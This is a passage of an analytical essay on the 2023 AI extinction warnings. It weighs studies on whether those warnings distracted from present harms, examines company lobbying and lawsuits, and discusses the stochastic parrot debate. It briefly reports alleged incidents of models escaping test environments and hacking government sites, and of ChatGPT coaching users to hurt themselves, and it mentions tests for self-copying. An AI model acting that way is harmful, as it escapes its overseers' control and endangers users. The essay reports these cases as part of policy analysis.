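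| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If fear of extinction distracted people from present harms, the numbers would be negative, but six of the seven are positive. Only one of the positive results is clearly distinguishable from chance, so the results are weak evidence that fear of extinction makes people more worried about present harms. They are better evidence that it doesn't make people much less worried.

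The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Taken at face value, it means that people who had just read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, perhaps because a biased hiring program looks small next to the end of humanity. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for Study 2, and with that many tests one or two will usually fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05 by luck. The P-value rounded to 0.00 before the adjustment, which would normally count as strong evidence, and was 0.051 after it. An adjusted value of 0.049 would have counted as a finding, so 0.051 shouldn't be treated as proof that there was no effect.

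Study 3 repeated the question with more participants, who rated every statement about present harms, whereas those in Study 2 had rated one chosen at random. This time the rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The simple average of the two results is a fall of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so British readers may have reacted differently. But the same headlines in Study 2 also raised the rated likelihood of present harms by 0.36, so even there it isn't clear that people were less concerned overall.

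The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than present harm, and less likely to cause it, which is reasonable. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Participants who rated an existential catastrophe as about as significant as job losses were probably not using the scale literally.

The claim in the article's title, that these narratives "do not distract", is stronger than the article's results. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

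Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through months of news about extinction. Distraction mostly works by keeping a subject out of people's minds, but being asked about bias reminds people of it, so the question may undo the effect it was meant to measure. Hoes and Gilardi had participants rank the harms in the first two experiments, which forced a choice between them, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the separate ratings.

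### Smaller and newer studies

Friedrich had run a much smaller experiment in 2023. In *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, students answered questions about AI safety and AI bias, and some had to think about one of the two topics first. Friedrich's summary, *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, gives the sample size as 82. Students who were more concerned about safety tended to be somewhat more concerned about bias, with a correlation of 0.28. Those who thought about safety first didn't consider bias any less important, and gave more support to policies against it. Thinking about bias first had no significant effect on students' views about safety.

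Friedrich concluded that the two causes were allies in the competition for public attention, but one significant result is weak support for that claim. Friedrich compared three measures in each direction, and with six comparisons there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one will look significant by luck. A sample of 82 is also too small to rule out a modest distraction effect. The experiment's findings are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's but add little to them.

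Later research suggests that warnings of extinction may be a poor way to get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. If warnings of extinction hardly move people, they are unlikely to distract them from other concerns. But they are then also unlikely to win public support for action on present harms.

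Experts haven't become fixated on extinction either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them chose from 24 kinds of risk the three that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The survey can't show whether the 2023 warnings distracted experts, because nobody knows what they would have chosen without those warnings.

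### Searches, followers and grants

Grunewald (2023) used public data in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, since it is difficult to run an experiment on a whole society's attention or money. Grunewald works on AI governance and admits to being closer to the safety side. The essay appeared in December 2023, nine months after the pause letter.

Grunewald used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations that ethics researchers care about. The model controlled for general interest in AI, which would otherwise make everything seem to rise together. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much searches normally vary), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League,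 which Joy Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3. Both effects are fairly small. A rise of 0.3 would move a typical week to about the 62nd percentile.

For ten of the 14, Grunewald couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. The other two clear results were a small fall for "AI ethics" and a rise of 0.4 for Emily Bender. The two clear falls were therefore for subjects, and the two clear rises were for a critic and a critics' organisation. This could have happened because reporters writing about extinction called critics for a reaction and readers then looked them up. That is only a guess from four results, but if it is right, the warnings made some ethics researchers better known without drawing much more attention to their subjects.

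Grunewald warned that the model was certainly wrong in some respects, because it probably missed confounding variables, which affect both of the things being compared. If *The New York Times* ran a story that mentioned both extinction and Bender, people would search for both, even if neither interest caused the other. "Copyright" is also a poor search term, since most people who look it up have no interest in AI. Searches for it were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before, so any loss would mean only that they would otherwise have risen more.

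Critics also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender all had sudden jumps in followers around the time the warnings were in the news. This shows that the dispute made them more prominent, though some new followers may have been there just to watch the dispute.

The evidence on funding is thin, but it suggests that ethics organisations hadn't lost their main donors. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, it gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years, which raised the yearly amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. That month it also gave the Algorithmic Justice League a grant worth about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its 2021 grant.

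But the Ford Foundation was never likely to move its money from racial justice to work on rogue superintelligence. If fear of extinction diverted funds, it more likely affected government research budgets, companies' internal teams or donors new to AI. Grants also take months to approve, so those made in August 2023 may have been decided before the warnings. Grunewald recognised this, and concluded only that the worst and quickest effects on funding were implausible.

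Grunewald's essay also considers environmentalism. Few people complain that climate change distracts from air pollution, although air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and defenders of the AI warnings sometimes cite this as a precedent. Grunewald isn't convinced, because nearly everyone who works on the environment accepts that climate change is real, while there is no similar agreement about extinction among people who work on AI.

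Grunewald concluded that the argument about distraction drew attention away from the question of how large the risks are, and there are good reasons to agree. Time spent on preventing extinction is wasted if the chance of it is negligible, even if no other cause suffers, but a 10% chance would deserve a great deal of time even if some other causes did suffer. Still, governments had to decide what to work on before anyone had settled the odds, so the warnings' effect on their priorities matters.

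### Laws, summits and guest lists

Grunewald's best evidence on lawmaking was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the safety of the most powerful models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and election interference. Swoboda and colleagues rely on the same order and cite Grunewald's essay, so the two works are not independent evidence. Introducing a bill also takes little effort, and nobody can say what the order would have contained without the warnings. Still, the order is hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction had displaced every other issue.

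Narayanan complained in 2023 that distant worries had "sucked up the oxygen". When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out in 2025, he wrote on social media that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and had thought so for more than a year. He no longer believed it applied to lobbying either. Since the executive order, he had seen many cases where safety and ethics campaigners benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

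A commenter on Friedrich's summary thought this harmony was a little too convenient. Some people who fear extinction have wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, because that would slow the race between them. Ethics researchers would see the same policy as concentrating power. Friedrich replied that competition law and taxes could deal with the power of the remaining companies. That is possible, but governments would have to limit the number of companies and restrain their power at the same time.

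The critics' strongest evidence is the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, officials said they would focus on two categories of risk, misuse of AI and loss of control over it. The government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's roundtables, four of which dealt with risks. One was about misuse, one about unpredictable leaps in capability, one about loss of control, and the fourth about everything else, including democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. In a statement to Parliament afterwards, the government reported that attendees had found the three risks with their own roundtables "particularly pressing".

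The guest list was narrow too. According to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's representative, Matt Clifford, said there would be only 100 attendees because the venue was small. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) quotes an open letter to Sunak in which more than 100 organisations complained that the summit had sidelined the workers and communities whom AI affects most, and that a handful of corporations were trying to shape the rules. The signatories listed in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* include the main British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

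Some civil society groups attended the summit, though ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* describes them as "very few". At least one minister there shared the concern. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* quotes the Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen as wanting "more people at the table to represent themselves", including more from poorer countries.

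The surveys and search data can't settle this complaint, because a minister who spends a day on loss of control can't spend it on wrongful arrests, even if voters remain just as worried about them. Similarly, when a meeting has only 100 seats, each seat given to one person is unavailable to anyone else, and the people left out have little say over the next agenda.

The government said that it didn't mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but that other international processes and each country's own laws were better suited to dealing with them. Grunewald found this plausible and compared it to a climate summit, which nobody expects to deal with litter. He counted the programme as some evidence that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, but thought the executive order was stronger evidence that it doesn't. The government's reason explains its choice of subjects, but not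 why it invited so few of the people affected, since union officials and human rights lawyers also have views about who should control powerful AI. Leaving present harms to domestic law is also fair only if countries have laws that deal with them.

It's also doubtful that the summit would have happened if nobody had warned of extinction. Sunak might have spent the two days on something unrelated to AI, in which case ethics researchers gained one roundtable rather than losing three. Kamala Harris also used the occasion to announce measures against discrimination and other present harms. Every claim about distraction is hard to settle because it depends on what people would have done otherwise.

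Official talk about extinction also didn't always reach the law. CEPS (2024), a think tank in Brussels, complained that fear of a rogue superintelligence was increasingly influencing decision makers. Among its examples was European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who alluded to human extinction in her 2023 State of the Union address. But CEPS also noted with relief that the European Union's AI Act doesn't mention extinction. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, so this shows that the warnings failed to displace a law already under way, but keeping such a law going is easier than starting a new one.

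By 2025 some critics were making a more moderate version of the argument. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems, says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to superintelligence getting "outsized attention" while existing models already need urgent regulation. This version can hold even if extinction is a real risk, but it depends on some idea of how much attention superintelligence should get.

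*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still calls the question contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms, and contrasts this with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The review leaves open how talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, funding, choice of experts and regulators' attention. Finding out would require following the same ministries and funders for years and recording whom they invited, what they funded and what they dropped.

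## Whether the warnings served the companies that build AI

Some of the people who warned that AI might end humanity also sold it. Critics suspected that their companies profited from the fear, and this hype charge combines three claims:

- Warnings of extinction advertise the product, because only a very powerful machine could kill everyone.
- They lead to rules that the leading companies help to write and smaller rivals can't meet.
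- They move blame from the products on sale today to machines that nobody has built.

A warning could do all of this even if the person giving it was sincere. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who knew many of the signers of the extinction statement, wrote in Undark in 2023 that most of them were probably genuinely afraid. He still thought that market forces had helped produce the statement and that a public fixated on extinction could benefit the industry.

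### Fear as advertising

In March 2023, the technology columnist Brian Merchant wrote that for someone in Sam Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". The Los Angeles Times repeated the line in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Calo explained that such warnings might work as marketing because a manager who hears that AI could destroy civilization won't necessarily avoid it, and may worry more about competitors who adopt it first. Politicians may have the same worry about China.

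Some of the people who gave the warnings had a stake in AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and Elon Musk was reportedly backing a competitor to ChatGPT soon after he signed the pause letter. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* said that Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had promoted both extravagant technology and fear of AI, though it acknowledged that they might be sincere. It also traced the fear to a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, long before companies had chatbots like ChatGPT to promote.

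In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) mostly advertised AI in the ordinary way. He described a landscaper with dyslexia who wrote his work emails with a tool built on OpenAI's models and credited it with helping him win a $260,000 contract. He called current models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and compared them to the autocomplete on a phone. His warnings were about later, more powerful models.

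Other companies that sold AI didn't warn of extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was sceptical of speculative predictions about what AI would be able to do. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, told the senators that AI was "just a tool". If fear were obviously good for sales, these companies would have had reason to give the same warnings.

Swoboda and his co-authors had pointed out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because AI's danger and its commercial appeal partly come from the same abilities. Making a cigarette deadlier doesn't make it more attractive to buyers, but a system able to outwit humanity would presumably also be very good at office work.

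But a company that profited from fear would have little reason to silence employees who voiced it. Swoboda and colleagues note that whistleblowers complained to American financial regulators in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities. Perhaps companies welcome vague warnings about future machines but dislike specific warnings about their own systems. Nobody seems to have measured whether the 2023 warnings brought in customers or investors. Microsoft had announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January of that year, before either open statement.

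### Licences for future models

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman gave critics their best evidence for the claim about rules. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, he asked the Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also asked that models have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as showing that they couldn't copy themselves onto other computers, and that independent experts check that companies complied.

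Senator John Kennedy then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman said he loved his current job. The exchange was light-hearted, but it shows how readily a legislator might let a company choose its own supervisor. In the *Los Angeles Times*, critics compared the executives' requests to those of Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then had a say in how lawmakers wrote it.

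Gary Marcus, testifying beside Altman, warned the senators about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant for it. He feared that rules only big companies could afford to follow would "keep out the little players." Altman had raised the same problem a moment earlier. He said the pressure should be "on us" and on Google, and that small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects needed room to work.

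His exemption would have protected most small companies, but not those that mattered most to OpenAI, because a startup would have needed a licence just as its models became good enough to compete with the leaders'. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and that this would help governments by giving them fewer companies to watch. Some safety researchers agree, but the argument is also very convenient for OpenAI, which is one of those few companies.

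Money doesn't easily explain Altman's request. He told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and that his pay covered little more than health insurance. But people also run companies for power and prestige, and Altman plainly wanted OpenAI to succeed.

He had not signed the pause letter. Natasha Lomas, a technology reporter quoted by Salon, noted that the extinction statement asked policymakers to reduce risk, whereas a pause could have stopped OpenAI from extending its lead. During a pause, rivals could have caught up with GPT-4 while OpenAI could not train anything better. A licensing agency would have taken years to set up and would not have held the company back in the meantime.

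### The threat to leave Europe

Eight days after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act but would "cease operating" if it couldn't (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, called this "blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023), and OpenAI soon said it had no plans to leave.

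Critics linked the threat to the Act's rules on copyrighted training data, but Altman said his objection was that lawmakers might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring extra safety requirements.

OpenAI had been lobbying against the "high-risk" label for a year. Documents obtained by TIME show that its staff first raised the matter with European officials in June 2022. In September they sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not "a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it in risky ways. They also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a model as high-risk if its output could pass for human work. Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever used a general model for a risky purpose, such as hiring, rather than on whoever built it.

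The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It contained a shorter list of duties for the makers of large models, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training data. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had commented at the request of policymakers and supported the separate category for large models.

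Altman's positions in Washington and Brussels were consistent. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks), which he said might take a long time to develop. A person could sincerely believe that GPT-4 was fairly safe and its distant successors dangerous. But OpenAI still wanted strict rules for products it didn't yet have and lighter ones for products it was selling, which was what the critics had complained about.

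The documents don't show that fear of extinction helped OpenAI get what it wanted. The company sent its paper before ChatGPT existed and eight months before the extinction statement. In it, OpenAI argued that its product was safe enough, as tobacco and energy companies ordinarily do about theirs.

### Blame for present harms

Calo thought companies preferred to discuss extinction because it was cheap, while correcting biased systems or compensating displaced workers would cost a great deal and annoy shareholders. He predicted that "mitigating the risk of extinction" would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

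The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who was much more optimistic about AI, made a similar argument. Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that while regulators worried about AI launching nuclear weapons, they weren't writing rules on privacy, transparency or competition that might reduce technology companies' profits.

Altman sometimes shifted blame from his company to social media platforms, though not to future machines. In London he said the platforms mattered more than language models in spreading disinformation, because a false story does little damage if nobody distributes it. Narayanan and Kapoor had made nearly the same point when criticizing the pause letter, so the argument isn't merely an excuse.

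At the hearing Altman accepted some responsibility for present harms. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether people could sue a company whose AI had ruined their lives, Altman answered that companies should have "clear responsibility". He did not claim the legal protection that websites have for what their users post. IBM's Montgomery warned senators against failing to hold companies accountable for the harm "that they're causing today", and she opposed a new agency. A company could therefore use present harms to argue against rules for future models, the reverse of what critics accused OpenAI of doing.

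### When lawmakers wrote the rules

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risk, was a test of the claims about rules and blame. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over a disaster. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it.

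OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though they should have liked it if they wanted rules that only the biggest companies could afford. OpenAI's chief strategy officer argued in a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules instead. The bill didn't require a licence, so in that respect it was milder than what Altman had asked the Senate for fifteen months earlier.

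Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, got many of the changes it wanted and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who had his own AI company by then, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation.

Calo's prediction did not hold here. People who feared a catastrophe had proposed something much more expensive than a workshop, and most of the leading companies fought it. But the episode also supports Whittaker's doubts about the executives' sincerity, because OpenAI opposed a modest version of what its chief executive had requested.

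The companies were again divided in 2025 over SB 53, a narrower bill that Newsom signed that September. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies that already followed federal or European safety arrangements as complying with state rules. By then Altman had also changed his message in Washington. In May 2025 he told senators that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier call for a licensing agency.

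Political spending followed a similar pattern. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who want light regulation of AI. Meta set up its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Companies and investors would be unlikely to spend so much to limit regulation if the warnings were bringing them the rules they wanted.

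Anthropic remains the best case for the capture theory, since a company that already publishes safety plans loses little when the law requires them. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Ethics researchers had used similar language in 2023 to ask for stronger rules on existing products, whereas Sacks wanted fewer rules overall. Anthropic would probably lobby the same way if it believed its own warnings, so its lobbying can't show which explanation is right.

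### The warnings in court

The warnings later became part of a lawsuit against the companies. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. The nonprofits cite warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Musk that AI could destroy civilization. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four.

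The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. They cite future dangers as well as past incidents, including cases in which models escaped from test environments and hacked government sites. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes them as complaining that only AI companies get to call making unsafe products "inevitable". Even the headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks, not extinction.

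The case shows that the warnings created a legal risk for the companies, which few critics considered in 2023. An executive who says in public that a product might destroy civilization will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the danger. No judge has ruled on the case, and the request to halt an entire industry is very ambitious.

Eight states have also combined the two kinds of harm in lawsuits, where concern about future AI hasn't replaced blame for current products. In October 2026 they sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. They want financial penalties for that and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

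Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Whittaker had said in 2023 that sincere executives would stop, and OpenAI did, at least for a while. However, it announced the pause while Florida was seeking the court order, so legal pressure may have influenced the decision as much as fear did.

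On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed, released a new statement declaring that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, its signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. Anthropic might answer that a careful company should be at the front of a race it can't stop, though every competitor can give the same excuse.

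If the accusation is correct, it is a reason to distrust Anthropic, but the argument that a capable machine might seek control is no weaker because an executive who profits from AI repeats it. Max Tegmark, who had argued at the Munk Debate that AI was an existential threat, signed the November statement, and so did Steven Pinker, who had thought such a threat was easy to avoid.

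## Whether language models are only stochastic parrots

Many critics called the warnings hype because they thought language models were much less intelligent than they seemed. If a program only recombines pieces of text, it is hard to see how a bigger version could outwit anyone. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed the complaints he was hearing about OpenAI in early 2023, including that people were overstating the intelligence of what was "merely a 'stochastic parrot'", a glorified autocomplete.

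Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng discussed AI risk in June 2023. Ng opposed the proposed pause, but both men wanted AI researchers to reach a consensus on the dangers, as climate scientists had on climate change, according to Analytics India Magazine. Ng thought that agreeing on technical questions, such as whether models understand the world, would help.

### The parrot and the octopus

In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues described a language model as a program for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text. It does this using "probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means random). They also said its text is not based on any intention to communicate or on "any model of the world".

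The argument behind the claim that language models are only stochastic parrots comes mostly from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University. The paper grew out of a long Twitter argument in 2018 and won a prize at the field's main conference, as *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts.

Bender and Koller call any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, a form. A communicative intent is what a person uses a form to get across. They define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, containing every pair (e, i) where people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. To understand e is to work out i. If somebody says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, which is outside language.

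A language model's training data contain only linguistic forms. According to Bender and Koller, these forms don't carry enough information for the model to learn what they refer to outside language, even if it trains on more text.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

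At first this works, because A and B mostly exchange small talk and O only has to produce the sort of thing B used to send. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often answered similar messages that way. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

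Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One reply was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and none of its five answers was eight. They thought this problem was beyond any pure language model, meaning one trained only to predict text.

Bender and Koller use the story to argue that text alone can't teach a system meaning, and that a system without meaning will eventually respond in ways that reveal the lack. The second claim has held up poorly. GPT-3, a pure language model that OpenAI announced the same year, could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples, and current chatbots give sensible advice about bears.

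The claim about meaning is much harder to test. Bender and Koller said that if a program that had never seen a translation learned to translate as well as programs trained on translations, this might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who reasons this way can keep the claim no matter how well a program performs.

Bender and Koller limited their 2020 argument to systems trained only on form. They conceded that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from code paired with tests of what it should do. Developers now train their leading models on images, on people's ratings of answers and on whether the code they write works, so the argument doesn't directly apply to most of the products people use today. Arguably it didn't quite apply to ChatGPT either, since OpenAI had given it extra training for conversation.

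Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, a talk to students, offered an updated thought experiment. You are alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food, but somebody has removed every book that contains pictures or foreign words. Can you learn Thai? Bender argued that you could do so only by bringing in outside information, such as by looking for a translation of a book you already know well. The argument is persuasive about people, but a language model reads far more than any person could, and experiments are a better guide to what it learns than imagining ourselves in its place.

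### The paper's other warnings

Most of the 2021 paper covers topics other than meaning, beginning with the emissions from training. Bender and her colleagues cited an estimate that one procedure for designing and training a language system emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. Google researchers, including Jeff Dean, later argued that the estimate was about 88 times too high for a company with efficient data centres. Bender and her colleagues also asked who bears the harm, noting that the Maldives may be under water by 2100 while nobody was building large models for Dhivehi, the country's language.

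Another worry was that even a huge sample of the web does not represent humanity fairly. OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Another large dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This filter removed pornography, but probably also a lot of writing by and for gay and transgender people.

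Bender and colleagues feared that developers were accumulating "documentation debt", meaning datasets that nobody had documented and that were now too big to document. Without documentation, people harmed by a model have little chance of finding out why. The researchers wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document. They also warned that users could extract personal information from models, and that extremists could fill message boards with fake supporters to make recruits feel that others shared their views.

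None of these warnings depends on whether a model understands anything. A model that understood every word could still repeat the prejudices in its training data, as people do. In her 2023 talk, Bender answered people who asked how it felt to see her predictions come true: "Those weren't predictions, they were warnings!" She also listed what the paper had missed, including the exploitation of workers and how enthusiastic people would be about synthetic text.

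### The replies of 2023

Days after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke implies that people may also just produce likely next words. Bender and Koller had already partly answered this by pointing out that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and that toddlers learn words best when an adult names something they are both looking at. Weil's (2023) profile of Bender for New York magazine rejects the comparison in its title, *You Are Not a Parrot*. How children learn doesn't settle what a machine could learn in another way, but it is relevant to what Altman implied about people.

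Geoffrey Hinton disputed the stochastic parrot view on CBS's *60 Minutes* in October 2023, saying that a machine has to understand a sentence to predict the next word very accurately. He had given GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that only the blue rooms needed repainting.

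In later interviews summarised by CEOInterviews, Hinton called the parrot claim "complete nonsense" and said that "you can't answer a question unless you understand the question". The second statement is false if taken literally, since a pocket calculator answers questions about sums without understanding them. His puzzle is better evidence of understanding because it requires several steps of reasoning about paint and time, though one puzzle can't rule out that GPT-4 had seen something similar.

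Hinton also rejected Yann LeCun's view that a system has to act on the physical world to understand it. *Acting on the world, and understanding the world* (Mulvany, 2023) repeats Hinton's remark that this is "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes. The remark counts against the strictest version of LeCun's view, but astrophysicists learned what "heavy" and "fall" mean by handling ordinary objects, long before they studied black holes.

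In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng (2023) argued more cautiously that models understand the world to some extent, while conceding that there is no accepted scientific test for understanding. He thought so partly because a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. Ng and Hinton agreed about understanding but disagreed about extinction, so someone can believe that models understand the world without fearing them.

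*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, tried to show that GPT-4 had understanding by testing it on tasks the researchers hoped it had not seen before. One task was to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and putting the laptop on top. Hanna and Bender called this kind of work junk science. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told *The New York Times* that big companies were turning the research paper into a form of publicity. The researchers had used an early version of GPT-4 that was never released to the public, so outsiders couldn't repeat the tests. The answer about the eggs is still impressive, but in 2023 nobody outside OpenAI could check how original it was.

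Language researchers were almost evenly divided. In a survey of 480 of them in 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". In a 2023 review of the dispute, Melanie Mitchell, who later argued against the existential threat at the Munk Debate, and her colleague David Krakauer wrote that until recently AI researchers had generally agreed that machines didn't understand the data they processed. They also suggested that language models might have a kind of understanding quite different from ours.

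One reason for the disagreement is that people were using "understand" for at least three questions:

- Performance: which tasks can a model do, including tasks unlike those in its training data?
- Internal models: does it keep track of the things its text is about, or does it only store patterns of words?
- Meaning: does it connect words with things outside language and with what speakers intend, as Bender and Koller require?

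### A model that learned Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied internal models in the board game Othello, a world much simpler than ours. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour. Every move must flip at least one disc, so nobody can tell which moves are legal without knowing where the discs are.

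Researchers generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. The model received only lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", with each of the 60 possible moves represented by an arbitrary symbol. The training data included no rules or description of the board.

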